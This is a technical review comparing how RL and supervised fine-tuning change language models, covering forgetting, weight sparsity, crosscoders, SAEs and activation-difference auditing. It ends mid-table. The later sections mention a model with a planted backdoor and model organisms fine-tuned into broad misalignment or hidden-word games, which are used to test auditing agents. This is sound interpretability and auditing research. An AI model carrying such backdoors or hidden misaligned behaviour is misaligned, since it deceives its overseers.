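If the source of the samples matters more than the loss, a model trained on its own output should stay closer to its starting point than one trained on a teacher's. Experiments on forgetting, the loss of older abilities during training on a new task, test part of this prediction. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. Their RL runs used GRPO with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty. In mathematics and chemistry, their SFT runs used correct answers from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, so they were filtered SFT on a teacher's samples. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on six benchmarks of older abilities barely changed under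 RL but fell substantially under SFT.

### Output divergence and forgetting

To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a task small enough to train to convergence many times. A three-layer network receives an image of a handwritten digit and is correct if it outputs any digit of the same parity, so 0 and 8 are both correct for a 4. The network had also learned to classify clothing, and they measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on that task. A quadratic function of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, measured only on the digit task, explained 96% of the variance in forgetting across both methods. Measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%, and the size of activation changes explained 52% to 55%. In the language models, the same divergence explained 71%.

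In one version of the digit experiment, SFT caused less forgetting than RL. The SFT labels came from the filtered distribution $\pi_+$ of the previous section, the always-correct distribution closest to the starting model. This method, which caused the least forgetting, is an idealised form of filtered SFT on the model's own output.

For the chemistry task, the team crossed the source of the samples with the use of incorrect responses:

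| | Correct responses only | Correct and incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Current model's samples | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models' samples | SFT | SimPO |

SimPO is a preference method similar to DPO but without a reference model. The two methods in each row had similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting. At the same accuracy, the methods in the top row had moved the model's outputs much less, as measured by KL divergence. The source of the samples therefore had a large effect, while the use of incorrect responses had little.

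1–0 Reinforce is plain REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward. Incorrect responses don't contribute to the update, so the method is filtered SFT with a new dataset at every step. The table does not include filtered SFT on a fixed set of samples from the starting model.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that policy gradient training converges on the always-correct policy closest to the starting model. But the proof assumes that each round refits the policy completely, or almost completely, to the filtered samples, whereas a gradient step goes only part of the way. In the dinner example, small policy-gradient steps lead towards a model that always recommends risotto, which has a divergence of 0.69 from the starting model. That is above the minimum of 0.51 but far below the 1.82 of the teacher that favours gnocchi.

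### How fresh the samples must be

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran the missing comparison in *Retaining by Doing*, training Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). They used filtered SFT on samples from a 70-billion-parameter Llama, filtered SFT on the starting model's own samples, or GRPO. The table gives the average fall in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points, for the two smallest models.

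| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, SFT on teacher's samples | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Llama 1B, SFT on own samples | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT on teacher's samples | 6.2 | 11.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT on own samples | 3.0 | 14.0 | 19.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Using the model's own samples helped with instruction following, but after training on MMLU it did slightly more damage than using the teacher's samples. This fits poorly with the prediction that filtered SFT on a model's own output should behave much like RL. Lowering the learning rate tenfold reduced forgetting, but the model failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

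When Qwen models sampled a new dataset, which was then filtered, at the start of every epoch (one pass through the training prompts), SFT matched or exceeded the accuracy of SFT on the teacher's samples, with mild forgetting or none. SFT on responses saved from a GRPO run also led to only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself, so the SFT loss is not the cause of the forgetting.

The algebra assumes unlimited samples, which may explain why it conflicts with the digit experiment. Chen and colleagues drew five responses per prompt and trained on the correct ones twice. A model minimises its loss on such a dataset by memorising the exact wordings. If the original model gave every token in a 100-token response a probability of 0.6, the whole response had a probability of about $e^{-51}$. A model that learned to repeat it verbatim would therefore have moved a long way, even though the original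 model was likely to produce each token. Fresh samples leave less chance to memorise, because the same wording rarely appears twice. But refreshing the samples each epoch makes them both more recent and less repetitive, and the experiment doesn't show which of these matters more.

Chen and colleagues also tested other explanations for RL's advantage. Removing GRPO's KL penalty changed little, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Plain REINFORCE, which does not compare a response with others to the same prompt, also caused little forgetting. On Countdown this is weak evidence, because REINFORCE improved the 8-billion-parameter Llama by only 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 for GRPO. KL divergence predicted forgetting less reliably than in the digit experiment. The correlation was 0.52, or about 27% of the variance. KL divergence distinguished GRPO from both kinds of SFT but did not rank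 the two kinds consistently.

One proposed explanation for why RL preserves old abilities comes from a simulation with bell curves. When the simulated model has a single peak, SFT, which minimises forward KL, preserves more of the old distribution than RL, which minimises reverse KL. When the model has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one that can move to the new task, RL preserves more. However, the two-peaked model has separate parameters for old and new behaviour from the start. The simulation therefore shows how RL could preserve old abilities in a model that stores them separately, but it doesn't show that language models do so.

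Models trained on the same prompts with different methods can differ in how well they learn the task. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), GRPO reached 77.8% accuracy on the main test, 10.9 points above filtered SFT trained on the same prompts. In a post hoc comparison, GRPO scored 7.7 points above a version of filtered SFT that repeated the sampling and training. A difference in internal features between two such models could therefore come from how well each learned the task.

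### Sparse updates and numerical precision

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after each stage of training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged after RL, a category in which they include DPO, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. They counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Further comparisons suggested that the source of the data mattered more than the type of loss:

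| Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|
| GRPO, Qwen 7B | 69–70% |
| Filtered SFT on own samples, Qwen 7B | 91.2% |
| Repeated filtered SFT, Qwen 7B | 69.4% |
| SFT on outside data, Llama 8B | 6.8% |
| DPO after SFT on similar data, Llama 8B | 81.4% |
| DPO without that preparation, Zephyr 7B | 7.7% |

These results fit the prediction better than those on forgetting. But the models and training recipes differ from row to row, and the amount of training also matters. During one RL run, the share of unchanged weights gradually fell towards 80%.

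The weights in these models are in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a change smaller than about 0.00006 is lost in rounding. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000005 for their larger models. The AdamW optimiser typically moves a weight by at most about that much per step, so changing the rounded value takes about a dozen steps in the same direction.

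If training updates bfloat16 weights directly, rounding permanently erases small updates. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that such training needs a higher learning rate to compensate. Many systems instead accumulate updates in a 32-bit master copy and round only the version that generates text. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that even then, more than 99.4% of the rounded weights stay the same from one step to the next in a GRPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) attributes this update sparsity to the conversion to 16 bits, based on measurements that find only weak sparsity in the 32-bit weights. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training entirely in 32 bits and got models with identical performance and no update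 sparsity.

Precision does not fully explain the difference between RL and SFT. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) tests whether each weight changed, allowing for the spacing of bfloat16 numbers at that weight's magnitude. By this test, RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while SFT typically left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. Most likely, RL makes smaller changes, and rounding then hides many of them.

This also affects how to interpret the "subnetwork". Mukherjee and colleagues found that two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. Small weights cross a rounding boundary more easily than large ones, so some of this overlap may reflect the sizes of the original weights. They also froze every weight that a full run had left unchanged and retrained the rest. All the resulting weights were within 0.0001 of those from the full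 run, and the model scored at least as well overall. One would expect this result if the frozen weights had hardly been moving in the full run.

*Scalpel vs. Hammer* (Rajani, Gema and colleagues) held more of the set-up constant by training one model on the same mathematics problems with GRPO and with SFT, using similar settings. Both methods changed the query and key weights most, which determine which positions attention reads from. SFT made larger changes than GRPO overall and altered the feed-forward networks in the middle layers more. To test whether those changes caused SFT's losses on knowledge questions, the team froze parts of the model during training. This helped on one benchmark and hurt on others, so the cause is still unclear.

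### Singular directions and circuits

Counting altered weights misses some of the ways a matrix can change. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as $W=U\Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are input directions, the columns of $U$ are output directions, and $\Sigma$ holds the strength of the mapping from each input direction to its output direction. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), an early draft, applied this decomposition to Llama 11B and Qwen 7B models that learned a card game through SFT followed by PPO. The strengths changed by at most about 0.005 at either stage. The directions appeared to rotate by 25 to 30 degrees where the strengths were largest and by nearly 90 degrees where they were smallest, in almost the same pattern for SFT and PPO.

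Small weight changes can cause large rotations. For example, if a matrix has 1 and 1.001 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, replacing each zero with 0.001 changes its singular values by about 0.0006 but turns its singular directions by 32 degrees. This happens because directions with nearly equal singular values are easily mixed. The matching rotation curves are therefore poor evidence that SFT and RL learned the same thing.

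Jin and colleagues also put the SFT model's directions into the RL model while keeping the RL model's strengths. On a version of the game with changed card values, Llama's accuracy fell from 16.2% to 10.6%, and Qwen's from 19.8% to 19.0%. Since the strengths barely differ between the two models, this nearly restores the SFT weights in the affected matrices. Llama's SFT model had scored 9.0%, so the drop mostly shows that reversing RL's weight changes removes the benefit of RL.

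The attempt to reverse SFT is more informative about separability. Restoring the original directions in the middle layers harmed the trained task most. Restoring them in the early and late layers recovered more of the ability to handle changed rules, often with less harm to the task. This suggests that some of SFT's side effects can be undone separately from the skill it taught, but not that the skill has its own feature.

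To see which connections a model uses, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, used edge attribution patching. An edge runs from the output $O$ of one component to the input $H$ of a later one. The method estimates how much the loss $\mathcal{L}$ would change if one removed that contribution:

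$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx-\langle\nabla_H\mathcal{L},\,O\rangle$$

One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every edge at once. The team compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning with GRPO (two pairs), PPO (one pair) or DPO (one pair). They used mathematics questions that both models in a pair answered correctly and at similar length, and computed the loss on the opening part of each model's own answer.

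On the MATH dataset, the average strength of the edges rose by 4% to 19% in one GRPO pair, depending on how much of the answer was used, and by 11% to 24% in the other. Under DPO, the change ranged from −4% to +2%. On a second dataset, College Math, average strength fell slightly in the first GRPO pair at three of four answer lengths. Online RL also generally spread importance more evenly over the edges, while DPO's results on this were mixed. The only DPO pair comes from a different model family, so the model or its training data may explain some of the contrast. Every pair starts from an already tuned model, and none compares RL with further SFT.

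### Sparse weights and shared features

A sparse weight change can affect more features than a dense one. Suppose a neuron takes input from a residual stream with 2,000 dimensions, and training should make it respond more to food, which is represented by the unit vector $v$. Adding $\varepsilon v$ to the neuron's incoming weights changes all 2,000 of them. It raises the neuron's response to food by $\varepsilon$ and changes its response to a typical unrelated feature by about $0.02\varepsilon$. If training makes the same change to only a fifth of the weights, the response to food rises by $0.2\varepsilon$ and the response to an unrelated feature changes by about $0.01\varepsilon$, so the ratio between the two falls from about 45 to 20. Changing a single weight typically affects the responses to food and to unrelated features about equally.

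Rank alone is no better a guide, because it counts every direction in which a matrix changed, however slightly. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, and Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank changes for every algorithm they tested, but a change with one strong direction and a little rounding noise would also have full rank.

Even the perfectly targeted change to the neuron would act through the food feature the model already had. Restoring the neuron's old weights would remove only the Italian preference, but ablating $v$ would not, so $v$ would fail the removal test, like the shared food coordinate in the first section.

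Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the models' activations, using a score for how well two models agree on which texts are similar to one another. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56 when each was compared with the starting model, though both had similar accuracy on the new task. SFT had evidently changed the model's representations far more. But the RL model's high score does not rule out a new feature, because a feature that activates only on a rare trigger would be inactive in nearly all of those paragraphs.

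## Which features each method adds, removes or strengthens

A similarity score shows how far a model's activations moved, but not which features changed. To identify those features, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on about 47,000 mathematics problems, once with SFT and once with GRPO, an RL method. They then compared each trained model with its starting model feature by feature. They conclude that SFT quickly adds many specialised features, whereas RL mostly keeps the existing ones and adjusts how strongly the model uses them.

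SFT and GRPO, the RL method, used the same problems but different responses. A larger model, Qwen3-32B-Instruct, wrote the SFT responses, and the team kept those that reached the correct answer. GRPO trained on the model's own responses. The study has no run of filtered SFT on the model's own responses, so it cannot show whether the loss or the source of the responses is responsible for a difference in features. The team attributes the differences solely to the training method, on the grounds that both methods used identical data.

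SFT also used a learning rate 50 times higher than RL's (0.00005 versus 0.000001), and the trained models differ in ability. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 26.0% to 68.4% with SFT and to 77.0% with RL. On SciQ, a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 51.8% with SFT but rose to 89.5% with RL.

### How a crosscoder attributes a feature to a model

A crosscoder processes the activations of two models on the same text. For each token, it takes the activation $h^O$ of the original model and $h^T$ of the tuned model (Shi and colleagues used the middle layer) and encodes them jointly into one list of feature strengths:

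$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(E^O h^O+E^T h^T+b\right)$$

The matrices $E^O$ and $E^T$ and the vector $b$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature $i$ has two decoder vectors, $d_i^O$ and $d_i^T$. The crosscoder reconstructs each model's activation from the shared strengths and that model's own decoder vectors:

$$\hat h^m=b^m+\sum_i f_i\,d_i^m,\qquad m\in\{O,T\}$$

Training minimises

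$$\sum_m\left\|h^m-\hat h^m\right\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\|d_i^O\|+\|d_i^T\|\right)$$

The first sum penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises every active feature in proportion to its strength and to the combined length of its decoder vectors. If a feature occurs only in the tuned model, a decoder vector for the original model would increase this penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training shrinks that vector towards zero.

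Shi and colleagues compare the two vectors with the normalised relative norm:

$$\mathrm{NRN}_i=\frac{\|d_i^T\|_1}{\|d_i^O\|_1+\|d_i^T\|_1}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A value of 1 means that only the tuned model uses the feature, 0 means that only the original does, and 0.5 means that both use it equally. Suppose the decoder vectors for a feature are (0.3, −0.1) in the original model and (0.9, −0.7) in the tuned one. Their norms are 0.4 and 1.6, so the NRN is 1.6/2.0, or 0.8. The feature contributes four times as much to the tuned model, but the original model already had it.

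The measure also ignores direction. Decoder vectors of (1, 0) and (0, 1) give an NRN of 0.5, although the feature points in unrelated directions in the two models. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared a model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning. Most shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, but some had low or even negative cosine similarity. The researchers interpret these as features that the two models use differently, so a model with an NRN near 0.5 for every feature could still have changed a good deal.

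Two crosscoders trained separately learn different dictionaries, and feature 2026 in one need not match feature 2026 in the other. To compare SFT with RL directly, Shi and colleagues therefore trained a crosscoder on the original, SFT and RL models together, with three decoder vectors per feature. Their model attribution score is each model's share of the total norm:

$$\mathrm{MAS}_m=\frac{\|d_i^m\|_1}{\|d_i^O\|_1+\|d_i^S\|_1+\|d_i^R\|_1},\qquad m\in\{O,S,R\}$$

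If a feature has norms of 0.4 in the original model, 1.6 in the SFT model and 0.5 in the RL model, its scores are 0.16, 0.64 and 0.20. A feature with the same norm in all three models scores one third for each.

### Many SFT-specific features and few RL-specific ones

In both Qwen models, most features had an NRN near 0.5 after either kind of training. After SFT, however, a substantial number exceeded 0.8, with some close to 1, and others were near 0, as though SFT had discarded them. After RL, very few features were near either extreme. The three-model crosscoder also attributed far more features strongly to SFT than to RL, and pairwise comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed the same difference.

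This pattern could arise because a teacher's samples push a model towards new features, while the model's own samples mostly reweight old ones. It could also result from differences between the losses or in the size of the weight changes. The SFT runs used a higher learning rate, so they could have moved the weights much further.

The text used to train the crosscoders may also have favoured SFT-specific features. Half of the 400 million tokens were general text and half were reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1. The SFT model had learned to imitate long reasoning traces from another model, and any feature for that style would probably be active in much of the corpus. None of the text came from the RL models, so the crosscoders had less chance to learn features tied to how those models write.

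### Why shared features can look exclusive

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identify two ways in which the length penalty can make a shared feature seem to belong to one model. They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose, in invented units, that a feature contributes 3 to the tuned model's activation and 0.8 to the original's. With $\lambda=2$, the value Shi and colleagues used, the best contribution $w$ for the tuned model minimises $(3-w)^2+2w$, so $w=2$. For the original model, $(0.8-w)^2+2w$ is lowest at $w=0$. The NRN is therefore 1 when it should be 3/3.8, or 0.79.

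In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one feature twice, once for each model. A shared feature with two decoder vectors of length 1 adds $\lambda(1+1)$ to the sparsity penalty per unit of strength, and a pair of exclusive features adds the same amount. Because the penalty does not favour either arrangement, a "food" feature that fine-tuning did not change could appear as one feature removed and another added. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions, in a crosscoder that compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B.

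To detect both errors, they developed latent scaling. It takes a supposedly new feature's contribution to the tuned model and finds the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations:

$$s_i^m=\arg\min_s\sum_x\left\|s\,f_i(x)\,d_i^T-h^m(x)\right\|^2$$

The original model lacks the feature if the ratio $s_i^O/s_i^T$ is near 0, and both models have it if the ratio is near 1. Repeating the calculation on the part of the original activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reveals shrinkage, and repeating it on the reconstructed part reveals decoupling. In the Gemma comparison, most of the 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model failed these checks.

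Most of the apparently exclusive features passed when the team trained the crosscoder with BatchTopK, which drops the length penalty and keeps only the most active features in each batch, about 100 per token here. Splitting a shared feature in two then uses two of those places instead of one. The team also tested whether the exclusive features affect behaviour by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features with the most exclusive norms closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's output distribution, measured by KL divergence, while the other half closed 6%. With the length penalty, the features that looked most exclusive did no better than the rest.

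Shi and colleagues used the length penalty and report no check like latent scaling, so they probably overcounted the features that SFT added and removed. Their RL crosscoders have the same weakness, and Minder and colleagues saw similar artefacts in models tuned with RL. But shrinkage makes a feature look exclusive to one model only if its contributions to the two models already differ, so it should inflate the count more for the model that changed more. The difference between the SFT and RL counts is still good evidence that the SFT models changed more, but weaker evidence that they gained more new features. Even BatchTopK could not show whether they did, because, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature learned in fine-tuning from an old one that has become active in different contexts.

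A crosscoder may also make the opposite error and leave out small changes. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to several unrelated things. They explain this by competition for limited places in the dictionary. A shared feature is penalised twice but improves two reconstructions, so it brings twice the net benefit. An exclusive feature must represent several things at once to be worth including. In synthetic data, the difference in frequency appeared with 700 true features and 1,024 places, but not with 450 features and 4,096 places. A rare or weak feature added by RL could easily be left out, which would make it look as if RL had added nothing.

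As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for what the models have in common. They forced these features to use the same decoder vector for both models and cut their penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual rate. The shared features absorbed much of the common activity, and the features exclusive to one model became rarer and easier to interpret. In one test, on a model with a planted backdoor, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the planted behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes another variant, for models that training has changed only narrowly, and includes examples of the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text when they are available. The share of the activations it explains is typically within one or two percentage points of the share standard crosscoders explain.

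### Early stabilisation and continuing turnover

To see when the features appeared, Shi and colleagues saved five checkpoints from each run, a fifth of an epoch apart, and trained a separate crosscoder on each. They listed the 50 features with the highest NRN at each checkpoint and counted how many recurred. The SFT lists overlapped heavily from early on, and later training mostly changed the order of the features. Successive RL lists had almost nothing in common until near the end of training. Shi and colleagues infer that SFT establishes its features early, whereas RL keeps replacing them.

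These crosscoders were trained separately, so the objection that led the team to build the three-model version applies here too. Even SAEs trained in exactly the same way learn different features, according to work by Paulo and Belrose reviewed in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026). If features were numbered arbitrarily, two lists of 50 from a dictionary of 30,000 would share 0.08 features on average. The heavy overlap for SFT suggests that the numbering partly carried over between crosscoders, perhaps because they all started from the same random weights.

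Noise could still explain the low overlap for RL. RL leaves nearly all features with an NRN close to 0.5, so there are few clear candidates for the top 50. Random variation in training each crosscoder could then determine which features rank in the top 50, and the list would differ between crosscoders even if the model had stopped changing.

Using a single dictionary for all checkpoints avoids the problem of matching features between them. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They trained one SAE on pooled activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its GRPO checkpoints, so each feature had the same direction at every checkpoint, and tracked the change in each feature's average strength at the last token of the prompt. Across 13 checkpoints, about ten features accounted for most of the change. The largest change was 0.013 at layer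 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output.

About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. Du and colleagues studied a smaller model, and they tracked features that stood out by the end of training, which makes continuity easier to find. Even so, their result gives reason to doubt that constant turnover is typical of RL. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) also found evidence of limited change, using a different method. In *Capsule Lens*, they measured the region of activation space that each of many concepts occupies. RL on mathematics narrowed a few of these regions at particular layers and left most nearly unchanged. The two teams share several members, and neither trained an SFT model for comparison.

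### The features said to control generalisation

The RL models also improved on several tasks outside mathematics, and Shi and colleagues looked for features responsible. For each of five multiple-choice benchmarks, they took the questions that the original model got wrong and the RL model got right, and compared each feature's strength in the two models at the final token. They selected features whose average increase exceeded 20% of the largest increase on that benchmark. Fifty features met this threshold on all five benchmarks for Qwen3-4B, and 16 did for Qwen2.5-7B.

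The selection rule picks features that RL strengthened, so they may have existed before RL. It also does not compare RL with SFT, which may have strengthened the same features.

The team then set the selected features to zero in the RL models and to a high value, 3.0, in the original models. The table shows the resulting losses and gains in percentage points. The team did not use LogiQA or PIQA to choose the features. The last column shows the accuracy of random guessing, based on the number of answer options.

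| Benchmark | Loss in RL model, 4B / 7B | Gain in original model, 4B / 7B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 46.2 / 21.9 | 36.3 / 12.5 | 25% |
| CommonsenseQA | 43.9 / 24.4 | 36.0 / 24.4 | 20% |
| HeadQA | 21.2 / 23.8 | 21.2 / 14.3 | 20–25% |
| SciQ | 14.0 / 44.4 | 38.0 / 55.6 | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | 33.3 / 20.0 | 33.3 / 40.0 | about 25% |
| LogiQA | 24.5 / 24.0 | 23.3 / 24.0 | 25% |
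| PIQA | 17.6 / 11.8 | 28.2 / 32.9 | 50% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that these features cause generalisation. However, they tested the interventions only on questions selected in the same way, which the original model had got wrong and the RL model had got right. The RL model therefore starts at 100% accuracy and can only get worse, while the original model starts at 0% and can only improve. Randomising the original model's answers would raise its accuracy by about 25 points on four-option questions. About half of the gains are no larger than guessing would produce, including all four on the two benchmarks held back from feature selection. On PIQA, which has two options per question, amplification corrected only about 30% of the answers.

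The gains on SciQ and ARC-Challenge exceed guessing, which suggests that some of the features carry useful information. But Shi and colleagues report no control with randomly chosen features, so readers can't tell how much of the damage or benefit depends on which 50 or 16 features were picked. They also don't report how many questions each benchmark had. A loss of 20% and a gain of 40% could mean one and two questions out of five, or 100 and 200 out of 500.

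Some of the selected questions may not be examples of generalisation. RL lowered Qwen2.5-7B's overall accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 77.6% to 76.1%, so more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Any two models with similar accuracy will disagree on some questions. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on the same benchmark, almost exactly what guessing would score. A model of its size probably has more commonsense knowledge than that, so RL may mainly have taught it to answer in the expected form. The removal test would also require measuring accuracy on questions that the models already answered correctly, and on unrelated tasks.

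Du and colleagues separated knowledge from form. Their strict score accepts an answer only if it is correct and inside the required tags, and their lenient score ignores the tags. The features that RL strengthened mostly marked arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical notation and breaks between steps. Adding them to the original model at layer 27 had almost the same effect as RL:

| | Original model | Original model with added features | After RL |
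|---|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Answers in the required tags | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Lenient accuracy changed only modestly, and random directions did not produce the same peak. The original model therefore already had most of what it needed to write in the new format and could be steered into doing so. The team also took 29 problems that RL had fixed in a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and sampled 64 answers to each from the model before RL, which solved every problem at least once.

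Reasoning was harder to reproduce. After 2,000 further training steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The team identified a small set of features related to arithmetic reasoning. Removing these features reduced mathematical accuracy substantially, while removing random or formatting features had a negligible effect. But adding the arithmetic features to the original model recovered only a small part of RL's gain. A model can depend on features that aren't enough to produce a skill on their own, since the skill may also need later computation that RL has changed or that has to respond to the problem as it unfolds.

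### How SFT reuses existing features

SFT models also rely heavily on features they had before fine-tuning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, uses crosscoders to study SFT on written-out reasoning, which improves reasoning but damages general performance. It attributes the improvement to repurposed features that the original and fine-tuned models share, and finds that SFT also suppresses features that only the original model uses. To test whether the two changes depend on each other, it blocks the training gradients that act on one group of features at a time. Blocking gradients on the shared features eliminated the reasoning ability, while blocking them on the base-only features preserved it.

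So the model could learn to reason without suppressing the base-only features, and the suppression appears to be a side effect separable from the skill. The skill itself depends on features shared with the original model, so deleting a few new features would probably not remove it. Some base-only features may be artefacts of decoupling, though, which could explain part of the result, since blocking an artefact would not be expected to do much. Steering with the features identified as responsible for reasoning improved base models by 3.46%, a small effect if those features carry the skill. The study does not compare SFT with RL.

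*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) seems at first to show much more extensive change. Chopra fine-tuned copies of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on four existing datasets, covering logical inference, mathematics, refusals and tool use, then passed their activations through SAEs trained on the model before fine-tuning. On logical inference, the raw activations at layer 22 kept a cosine similarity of 0.960 to their original values, but the similarity between feature strengths fell to 0.557. At layer 7, the figures were 0.996 and 0.874.

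Chopra infers that the meaning changed greatly even though the activations were stable. This is possible because activations can change substantially and still have a cosine of 0.96. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a few dimensions can dominate the cosine between activations. Suppose every activation has a constant component of 10 in one direction and a component of 2 that depends on the text. If the text-dependent component is replaced by one of the same size at right angles to it, the vector changes from (10, 2, 0) to (10, 0, 2), and the cosine between the two vectors is 100/104, or 0.96.

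The SAE can also exaggerate the change, because it sets a feature to zero when its input falls below a learned threshold. If the threshold is 1, and training lowers one feature's input from 1.05 to 0.95 while raising another's from 0.95 to 1.05, the feature strengths change from (1.05, 0) to (0, 1.05). The cosine similarity between these two lists is zero, although each input changed by only 0.1. Chopra does not test a random disturbance of the same size, which would show how much of the fall to 0.557 comes from thresholds like this.

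He also concludes that refusal training is unusual in disrupting more features at layer 7 (30) than at layer 22 (10). These totals follow from his method, which counts the ten most affected features for each unusually disruptive direction of change. There were three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Similarly, 40% of the features that training on logical inference disrupted at layer 22 were related to computer code, but that is four features out of ten.

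The dictionary in these experiments is frozen, so it has no entry for a feature that SFT created. Such a feature could appear only as an unusual combination of old ones, or be missing from the reconstruction. The same fall in similarity could occur if the model only reused its old features in new combinations.

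## The traces that narrow supervised fine-tuning leaves in activations

Researchers can see some of what fine-tuning changed without a dictionary of features. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) subtracted the original model's activations from the tuned model's on text unrelated to the training. The average difference was often enough to identify the subject of the fine-tuning. All the planted behaviours they studied came from SFT on narrow datasets, not RL, so their main comparisons are between models before and after SFT, and between SFT with and without unrelated text mixed in.

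### From an average difference to a guess about training

The method runs both models on about 10,000 samples of ordinary text and records the residual stream at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. At each position $j$ it computes

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x\left(h^T_j(x)-h^O_j(x)\right)$$

where $T$ is the tuned model, $O$ the original and $N$ the number of samples. Changes that depend on the particular text tend to cancel. If the difference is (3, 1) on one text and (3, −1) on another, the average is (3, 0), which is the part that training adds everywhere.

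The team mainly used a technique called Patchscope to turn this vector into words. They gave the tuned model a prompt that followed a repeating pattern (man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello) and ended in a question mark. They then replaced the activation at the question mark with the rescaled difference and looked at which tokens the model predicted next. The example words can leak into the predictions, so the team used three sets of them and kept only tokens that ranked highly with all three. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference at the first token produced "Cake", "Culinary" and "masterful". At each tuned model's best token position, a grading model given the training topic rated between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens as relevant.

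The team also steered the tuned model by adding the difference at every position while it answered 20 ordinary prompts. They chose the steering strength by searching for the point where the text became incoherent. The steered responses resembled the training data in content and format.

In a blind test, an agent based on GPT-5 received the decoded tokens and the steered and unsteered responses, and had to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. It could also ask both models a limited number of questions. A black-box agent received only the unsteered responses and could ask up to 50 questions. Another model graded the guesses from 1 to 5. For a model fine-tuned on false baking facts, a guess had to identify the topic to get a 2, and specific claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450 degrees, to get a higher grade.

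### What the agent could identify

The tests covered 33 model organisms built from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters:

- Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, usually 40,000 of about 500 tokens each. The five subjects included cake baking, Roman concrete and a vote on abortion in Kansas.
- Six had learned from bad medical advice, risky financial advice or material on extreme sports, and had become misaligned more generally.
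- Six played a game in which they gave hints about a secret word.
- One had acquired a love of cats from training on number sequences, an effect known as subliminal learning.

The table gives the share of organisms for which each agent reached a given grade. GPT-5 Chat is a weaker model without extended reasoning, and its results come from a single run.

| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
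|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
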